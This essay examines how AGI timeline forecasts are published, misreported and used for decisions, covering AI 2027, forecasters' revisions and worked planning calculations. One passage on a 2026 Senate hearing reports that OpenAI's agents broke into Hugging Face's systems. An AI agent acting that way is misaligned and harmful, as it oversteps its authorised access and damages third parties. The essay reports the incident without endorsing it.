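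Eli Lifland also learned from being wrong. In 2021, his median forecast for AGI was 2060, according to the AI Futures Project. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he moved his median to about 2050. Without a written forecast, he might have convinced himself that he had expected that progress all along.

Published forecasts can also show readers which forecasters to take seriously. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the coming years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the story's publication date might take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, and then limited what he could publicly say about the future.

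Sharing dates may do harm by leading forecasters to copy one another. Lifland moved his median to 2035 in mid-2024, and attributes this at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Wiblin (2026) describes short timelines spreading through the AI world in early 2025, then giving way later that year to longer ones than before. Five similar dates may therefore be much weaker evidence than five independent estimates. But keeping forecasts private wouldn't solve this, since the people around Lifland influenced him, and it would make the copying harder to see.

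### Is enough already known?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made a more practical objection in 2025. She thinks people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, so they should be working on solutions. Her solution is an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, which she thinks makes sense across a wide range of timelines. She considers a plan too fragile to be worth pursuing if every new forecast upsets it.

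She has seen people abandon promising projects because the greatest benefits might not come until 2029, and then spend months looking for faster ones, as if only work finished before the median date counted. She also thinks dates frighten newcomers without helping them act, and lead people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger.

One reader agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but thought this was a reason to use the whole distribution. The reader also pointed out that most people, including many who will make important decisions, don't share Elmore's view that powerful AI is near. The reader added that well-grounded forecasts had helped get governments' attention. Elmore thought officials would be easier to persuade once the public was worried.

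Elmore's objection is strongest against small revisions, since moving a median from 2028 to 2030 should change few sensible plans. It is weaker against publishing any date at all, because a campaigner for a pause has to explain why it should happen now. "Too close" is already a claim about timing, but it gives no number that others can check. Elmore also granted that a good timeline could help with outreach, and gave *AI 2027* as an example.

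### *AI 2027* in the news

*AI 2027* was extremely successful as outreach. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and video adaptations drew millions of views. The year in the title probably helped it spread, but it also made the forecast easy to misread.

The AI Futures Project says it emphasised uncertainty several times in the scenario, but many journalists still treated it as a firm prediction. The Week did so in June 2025 in *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality*, which presented the scenario next to the 2047 median from the survey of AI researchers.

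When the group released a new model around the end of 2025, the press reported that Kokotajlo had retreated. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a republished Guardian story, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "leading AI doomsayer". Inc magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, saying that he had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and that he and his co-authors were now going back on their predictions. In fact, the scenario has two endings, and humanity survives in one of them.

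The AI Futures Project answered in January 2026 with its clarification of what it had forecast and when. It also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, and made Kokotajlo's settings, instead of Lifland's, the default on the new model's website. The clarification includes a history of both men's medians for AGI, from which these are taken:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
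|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First half of 2022 (July for Lifland) | 2029 | about 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

(The group inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities he gave for 2040.)

Between 2018 and January 2024, Kokotajlo brought his median date forward by more than 40 years. The change that made headlines was a subsequent delay of less than three years, which he had largely reversed by November 2026. A reader who had relaxed that January because AI was "buying humanity time" would have been misled.

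The clarification was accurate, but probably few of the people who saw the headlines read it. The year in the title also worked against the authors' warnings about uncertainty. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose title again contains a year, though this time for a plan to delay superintelligence.

The coverage illustrates a common fear, that a missed year will discredit the forecasters and their cause. This is likely when forecasters name a single year, even if the forecast is good. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave 2028, his most likely year, a 73% chance of passing without the milestone, so an audience that took 2028 as a promise would probably call him wrong even if his probabilities were perfect. People might then dismiss the danger along with the date, although AI that arrives five years late could be just as dangerous.

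The damage to Kokotajlo's reputation seems limited so far. A Senate subcommittee invited him to testify eight months after the stories about him pushing back his forecast. But 2027 hasn't passed, and a decade without AGI would test his reputation much more.

### Dates from company leaders

The heads of AI companies have a stronger motive than most forecasters to publish early dates for AGI, because the belief that it is near helps them attract investors and staff. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that even their warnings of catastrophe help them, by distracting officials from the harm that AI already does.

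The clearest case of a date reaching a senior official is a May 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, in which she argued for a more flexible EU budget. According to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said that 90% of the current budget was allocated in advance, and gave AI as an example of why this was a problem. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, people thought AI would "approach human reasoning" only around 2050, but the Commission now expected this in 2026.

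The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for the evidence. After about three months, the Commission named three company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. More than 70 scientists then asked von der Leyen to retract the claim, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. In their letter, copied in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they call the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". But the Commission also named Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and university professor, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025).

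The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. By then the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had already quoted von der Leyen's sentence to show that rapid progress had surprised even senior politicians. A reader could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation of what the companies had said.

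It is less clear that the date did any damage. A flexible budget is a reasonable response to uncertainty about AI, whether the right year is 2026 or 2050. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) describes a wider harm from policies built on speculation. It cites the EU's plan to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and a generative AI project for the Commission's own staff that will cost about €7 million. But ordinary demand for AI could explain both, so they don't show what the EU would have done without the executives' forecasts.

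The prediction has held up better than its critics expected. In 2026 AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow, so "approach human reasoning" now seems to understate what AI can do, at least in mathematics. But the phrase is so vague that one person could have judged the prediction true in 2025 while another could still judge it false today.

Amodei's own forecast was more careful. He said a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. With 2026 nearly over, that year looks wrong. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in September. A country of geniuses should presumably be leading nearly all of it. But the share had been below 1% in February, and the AI Futures Project's extrapolation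 from Anthropic's figures on automated research pointed to late 2027, so 2027 is quite plausible.

He will be hard to grade even if 2027 passes without it, because "possibly" could mean 20% or 60%. The miss would hardly count against him at 20% but would be a noticeable failure at 60%. Only "almost certainly no later than 2030" carries much risk of being clearly wrong.

His financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to assume that the date is too early. Company leaders also know about unreleased models and their own plans, so their dates can reflect information that outsiders lack. Kokotajlo had the opposite incentive. According to 80,000 Hours, he gave up millions of dollars in OpenAI shares when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This makes it more credible that he believes his forecasts, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

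### Do short dates speed up a race?

A more serious fear is that early dates are partly self-fulfilling. If two companies or governments both believe that AGI is two years away, each may spend more and test less to avoid coming second. A forecast's reasoning could also help developers directly. Yudkowsky named mixture of experts as a technique that might make training more efficient, but wrote that he would not have mentioned it if he had thought it promising.

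An outsider's date probably has little effect on the companies. They can see their own results, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that Anthropic and OpenAI are already racing each other towards superintelligence. Politicians have less information, so a published date could affect them more. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research led to an argument about China at the Senate hearing in September 2026. Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government would let AI agents act unchecked, given how tightly it controls the internet.

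Believing in a short timeline can also lead people to ask for a slowdown rather than a race. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Earlier that month, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

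But signing a statement is easy. Kokotajlo testified in September that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to pace AI development but had not yet meaningfully done so. If the companies keep accelerating while their leaders call for restraint, the statement will be poor evidence against the race argument.

### What effect have the dates had?

According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but nobody has shown that it changed any of his decisions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing where members of Congress treated AGI as near. One of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wanted neither American nor Chinese AI released until people knew it was safe. Lawmakers had also watched AI improve quickly and heard from many experts, so we can't tell how much of their concern came from published dates.

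In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He used the forecast to argue for much more openness about AI companies' work. He also wanted the companies to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. He presented the date responsibly, with an event, a probability and a reason to act, although he and his colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates only six weeks afterward.

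Liu reports that the senators asked mostly about other things, and that the hearing focused on a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Josh Hawley, the chairman, asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause. The break-in seems to have made a stronger impression than a forecast. Even such events have limited influence, though. Earlier that month, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found that politicians were too busy with other work to pass AI bills, despite a series of alarming incidents.

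There is little sign that early dates had caused widespread public alarm by the time *AI 2027* came out. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of Swedes, found that their expectations matched neither those of people who predict an AI catastrophe nor those of AI enthusiasts. Its conclusion raises the opposite worry, that governments may spend too little on safety if the public thinks transformative AI is unlikely. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of dates directly by showing some people a forecast with a date and others the same forecast without one, then comparing what they do.

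Publishing a date seems worthwhile if the forecaster also states the event and its probability. Lifland corrected himself because he had written his forecasts down, and critics could find the faults in the *AI 2027* model because it was public. The best-documented harm is misreporting, much of which came from the single year in the *AI 2027* title. But a race between governments would be far worse than bad headlines, so good evidence that published dates were encouraging such a race could reverse this judgement.

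## How should a forecaster state and use a fine-grained timeline?

A timeline needs only as much detail as the decisions that depend on it require. Someone choosing between two jobs that both start next month may not care whether transformative AI is more likely in 2031 or 2034. But someone about to spend five years on a book should care about the chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, which they can't work out from the median date alone.

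### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord argues in an essay for the research group Forethought that everyone should have a wide distribution, first because well-informed people still disagree about the date. Someone with a narrow range has to think that those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals they should do so about half the time. Ord's second reason is that the experts' own distributions are wide, even when their medians are far apart.

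Ord thinks a reader could do much worse than mix the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. A rough calculation shows what mixing does. Suppose each of them had thought the chance of arrival was the same every year, and give each a third of the weight. The chance of arrival within t years is then

1 − (2^(−t/4) + 2^(−t/13) + 2^(−t/40)) / 3,

which reaches 10% after a little over one year, 50% after 11 or 12 years, and 90% after about 73 years. Their real curves had a different shape, but this mixture looks quite like Ord's own forecast, which has a median 12 years away and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

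Forecasters should get equal weight only if their reasons are equally good, and a reader who can tell that one of them knows more may end up with a narrower range. A wide distribution can also be wrong about the next few years. Ord's distribution gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by early 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The milestones differ, but someone who takes expert disagreement as seriously as Ord recommends should probably now go above 10%. Giving a quarter of the weight to a 50% estimate from Lifland's group, and the rest to Ord's 10%, would raise the figure to 20%.

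Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by US presidential term to show why planning around a single date is a bad idea. The next term was the most likely, but at only 35%, so a person who planned for it alone would probably have been wrong. AI had a 28% chance of coming sooner, before their work was finished, and a 37% chance of coming later. If it came later, they would have given up projects that needed more time, and might have built their plans around politicians and companies that no longer mattered.

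Ord expects the world to have changed a lot if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035. By then, US export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and today's leading AI companies may have collapsed when a bubble burst. He therefore thinks people who take late dates seriously should tie their plans less closely to whoever is in power now.

He recommends hedging. People are least prepared for an early arrival, so he would put somewhat more effort into it than its probability alone justifies, while keeping some projects that need five years or more. He thinks governments do too little about early dates, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little about late ones. He also warns officials against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick the date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry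 on as if it won't. He advises against waiting for experts to agree, because they probably won't until there is only time for hasty measures.

Ord uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI only about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value. He previously believed there was no time to write another. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

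### Should early dates get extra weight?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Ord about wide distributions but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. Fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon, so each of them matters more. Early arrival is also riskier, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. Finally, he expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than the reverse. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five.

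One reader doubted that planning for early dates does so little harm. They thought Anthropic and other companies had used the belief that AI is coming soon to justify joining the race, and had then sped it up. Another reader disagreed with Ord that people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival, arguing that too few of them are trying to delay it.

Delaney makes Greenblatt's point about carrying work over in *What timelines to act on*, but with an important exception. Someone who prepares for an early date has time to make a new plan if it passes, while someone who prepares for a late date may have no time if AI arrives early. But some work, such as building a community of researchers, takes years and can't be hurried at the end. Delaney suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution, which for Ord would fall between about 2031 and 2038. Delaney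 admits that this is a simplification. People in different positions should specialise even if they agree on the forecast, because employees of leading AI developers can do most about very early dates and school pupils can do most about later ones.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The effective altruism movement, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. The note also estimates that, without an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because institutions would have longer to prepare. Someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have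 to cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case for the earlier date to deserve more attention.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet this condition, but that funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend billions of dollars usefully in a year. The 30–50% figure is very uncertain because it depends on guesses about things like how much influence China will have. Even so, the note gives a good reason to doubt that everyone should favour early dates. Two people with the same timeline can sensibly make different plans because one can offer expertise now and the other has money.

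### Which differences change a decision?

Greenblatt thinks moderate differences in the median timeline matter little for deciding what to do. He would not expect a median of 15 years to lead to very different choices from a median of 6 years. But a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated within three years, rather than a 20% chance, could change a strategy substantially.

An example with invented payoffs shows when he is right. A funder can support a quick project worth 6 units for certain, or a long one worth 10 units if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that AI arrives first, the long project is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, so it beats the quick one when p is below 40%.

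The table compares a forecast with a median of 6 years and one with a median of 15, again assuming the same chance of arrival every year:

| Time the long project needs | Median 6 years: chance AI comes first | Value of long project | Median 15 years: chance AI comes first | Value of long project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 29% | 7.1 | 13% | 8.7 |
| 5 years | 44% | 5.6 | 21% | 7.9 |
| 10 years | 69% | 3.1 | 37% | 6.3 |

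Greenblatt is right on both counts for a three-year project. The funder should choose that project with either median, but raising the chance of arrival within three years from 20% to 50% would cut its value from 8 to 5 and make the quick project better. For a ten-year project, the median matters a great deal. A funder with the 6-year median who chose the ten-year project would get only slightly more than half the value of the quick project. Greenblatt's claim therefore applies better to people whose work produces results within a few years than to someone founding a university department.

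The example also shows that an error of a few percentage points matters little. The funder should choose the long project at 39% and the quick one at 41%, but the long project is worth 6.1 in the first case and 5.9 in the second, against 6 for the quick one, so a wrong choice loses only 0.1. A funder who believes 35% when 45% is right chooses the wrong project and gets 5.5 instead of 6. One who believes 25% when 15% is right still chooses the right project. Small errors can matter to someone spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but most people would gain more from checking whether their forecast is wrong by 30 points.

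They would also benefit from checking the payoffs. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished research may still be useful if AI researchers take it up, since it gives them a direction that people have already thought about. If a late project were worth 2 units instead of nothing, its average value would be 10 − 8p, and the choice would flip at 50% instead of 40%. That ten-point shift is far larger than the difference between a forecast of 27% and one of 30%.

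*Timelines to what?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), considers someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree, which would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If the forecast for transformative AI is a single date, the end of 2033, the two choices tie, because seven ordinary years of work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. The degree is only slightly better when the forecast is a whole distribution of dates.

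The essay then shifts from when AI will arrive to when people will make the most important decisions about it. Greenblatt put 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These dates are later on average than his dates for the technology because some of the most important decisions are about how to use it. Finally, the essay triples the weight of the years before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

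A simple way to reproduce the results is to let each period's work count in proportion to its share of the importance:

| What the calculation uses | Start work in 2027 | Take the degree first |
|---|---|---|
| One date, the end of 2033 | 7 | 5 × 1.4 = 7 |
| Importance of decisions | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63 |
| Importance, with extra weight on early years | 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 | (24 + 19) × 1.4 ≈ 60 |

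(The years after 2036 drop out because the degree makes no difference by then.)

The second row is so close that moving just over two points of importance from 2029–2036 to the years before 2029 would reverse its result. Fine detail does change the choice here, but again the options are then worth nearly the same. The multiplier that gives early years extra weight matters far more. Any value above 1.2 would favour starting work at once, and the essay uses 3, a number taken from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that this number could be completely wrong. A student facing this choice would learn more by examining the multiplier than by refining the date.

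People who don't want to do these sums can use a rougher test from the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Responding to the November forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he rejected both plans that assume the world has until after 2027 and plans that collapse if 2027 passes without the crucial events.

### Stating the forecast

A forecaster often doesn't know what decisions readers face, so a published timeline has to let each reader find the probability they need. The first step is to specify the event being forecast. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may be counting down to, including an AI with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. These could happen years apart.

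New evidence can also affect them differently. Tom Davidson, who built the updated version of the biological-anchors model, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's November report on Anthropic was strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A forecaster who called both milestones "AGI" could not have told readers which forecast had changed.

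The forecaster should also name a judge and say what evidence the judge will use. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that some kinds of automation will be slow and messy to assess, especially if a company does not release its best models. A judge who relies on public evidence might then give the wrong verdict for months. The forecaster should still give a probability for the event itself, because forecasting the judge's opinion leads to the kind of confusion that the LEAP panel ran into.

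The forecaster should next give points on the curve. Three to five are usually enough, including at least one within the next few years, when Greenblatt's argument suggests that differences matter most. She should ideally find some points by choosing a year and estimating the probability, and others by choosing a probability and estimating the year. The 2016 survey found that people answer these two kinds of question differently, so trying both can help her catch contradictions before publishing. She should also give the chance that the event never happens, since readers can't otherwise tell whether her median leaves those cases out.

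Ord's readers disagreed about how many numbers the public can follow. One suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, because American families already understand the ranges of test scores that universities publish. The person who had asked for advice thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people. For conversation, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This drops most of the detail but keeps the spread, which a single year would lose.

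Readers also need to know what the forecast assumes about pauses and catastrophes. A campaigner for a pause wants to know when AI would arrive without one, while a person saving for retirement wants a date that accounts for the chance of a pause or a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some year without a pause and a 20% chance with one, and gives a pause a 25% chance. Her overall figure is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. If she publishes only the 60%, the saver will overestimate the chance of early arrival. A critic who sees only the 50% can't tell whether to dispute her view of the technology or her view of how likely a pause is.

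A forecaster's independent estimate and her final view after hearing from others are both worth publishing, because the first is better for combining with other forecasts and the second is better for making decisions. Suppose two forecasters independently reach 60% and 20%, compare notes, and each publish 40%. Readers see two experts who agree and may become more confident, although the experts' evidence points in different directions. For this reason, Greenblatt usually states numbers close to his independent view. When he gives weight to other experts, his distribution becomes a bit wider and its median later.

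Rounding to the nearest five or ten percentage points is usually fine in the middle of the scale, where extra digits added little accuracy even in superforecasters' short-range forecasts. Small probabilities need more care, because readers who see 2% rounded to zero could ignore something they may want to prepare for. When two reasonable models give different results, publishing both is more informative than publishing only their average, because a reader may have a good reason to reject one of the models.

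Finally, forecasters should date and explain each revision. Eli Lifland's record of his medians for AGI, published by the AI Futures Project, is a good example. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to his group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. Readers can see from these explanations, as they couldn't from the dates alone, that much of the shift came from changes in method. Keeping old forecasts easy to find also makes journalists less likely to compare the wrong numbers, as they did with *AI 2027*.

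### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Suppose a forecaster says "AGI by 2030" because her own model has its median there. With invented numbers, a full statement could look like this:

> On 5 December 2026, I forecast when AI systems will exist that could do at least 99% of the jobs people did fully remotely in 2025, as well as those people and at no greater cost, whether or not employers use them. Each January, three named judges from outside the AI companies will use public evidence and their own tests to decide whether this had happened by the end of the previous year. My probabilities are 10% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2042, with a 5% chance that it never happens. They allow for pauses and catastrophes. Without a pause of a year or more, I would say 45% by the end of 2030. My own model gives 50% by that date, but I lowered this to 40%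 because several people whose judgement I trust expect slower progress. Other models I find reasonable give between 30% and 55%. I have no strong reason to prefer 40% to nearby numbers, but I would like to be scored on it. In September I gave 30% by the end of 2030, and I raised it because of METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

The original slogan sounded like a prediction that AGI would arrive by 2030, but this forecaster thinks it slightly more likely that it won't. In conversation, she could say there is about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and that it could easily take until the 2040s. She can put the full version on a web page for anyone who wants to check or use it.

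Even with this statement, the judges may disagree about the last few per cent of jobs, and a good enough model may exist for months before they can test it. But they would be arguing about one event and a known set of evidence, and that dispute is easier to settle than one about whether "AGI" has arrived.

### Reading someone else's forecast

Most published timelines will not come in this form, so readers have to work out some of it themselves, starting with what the named year represents. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander advised readers to treat *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw about a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. A reader who took this advice would not have been very surprised by slower progress, but would still have had good reason to prepare.

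Comparing several statements from company leaders is useful. Redwood Research found that some of Anthropic's wording, such as "we expect", implied a probability above 50% for powerful AI by early 2027, while other statements did not. Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as leaders promise is a reasonable correction over a period of months, but nobody has tested it on forecasts of transformative AI.

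When many forecasts move together, readers should check whether they have the same cause. Several of the revisions in November 2026 followed the same METR report, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent discoveries. Mowshowitz thought many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. Forecasters who move their dates in the same direction can also still disagree. Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier, but put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 below 50%, whereas Lifland's group considered it likely. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if no one tried to slow development.

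A reader with a decision to make should then look for the chance that AI arrives within the time their plan needs, which a median alone doesn't provide. Suppose two forecasters both give a median six years away. One thinks the chance is the same every year until AI arrives, which implies a 29% chance within three years. The other is almost sure that it will take between five and seven years, which implies a chance close to zero. Someone considering a three-year project should ask for the chance within three years before asking whether the median is 2032 or 2033.
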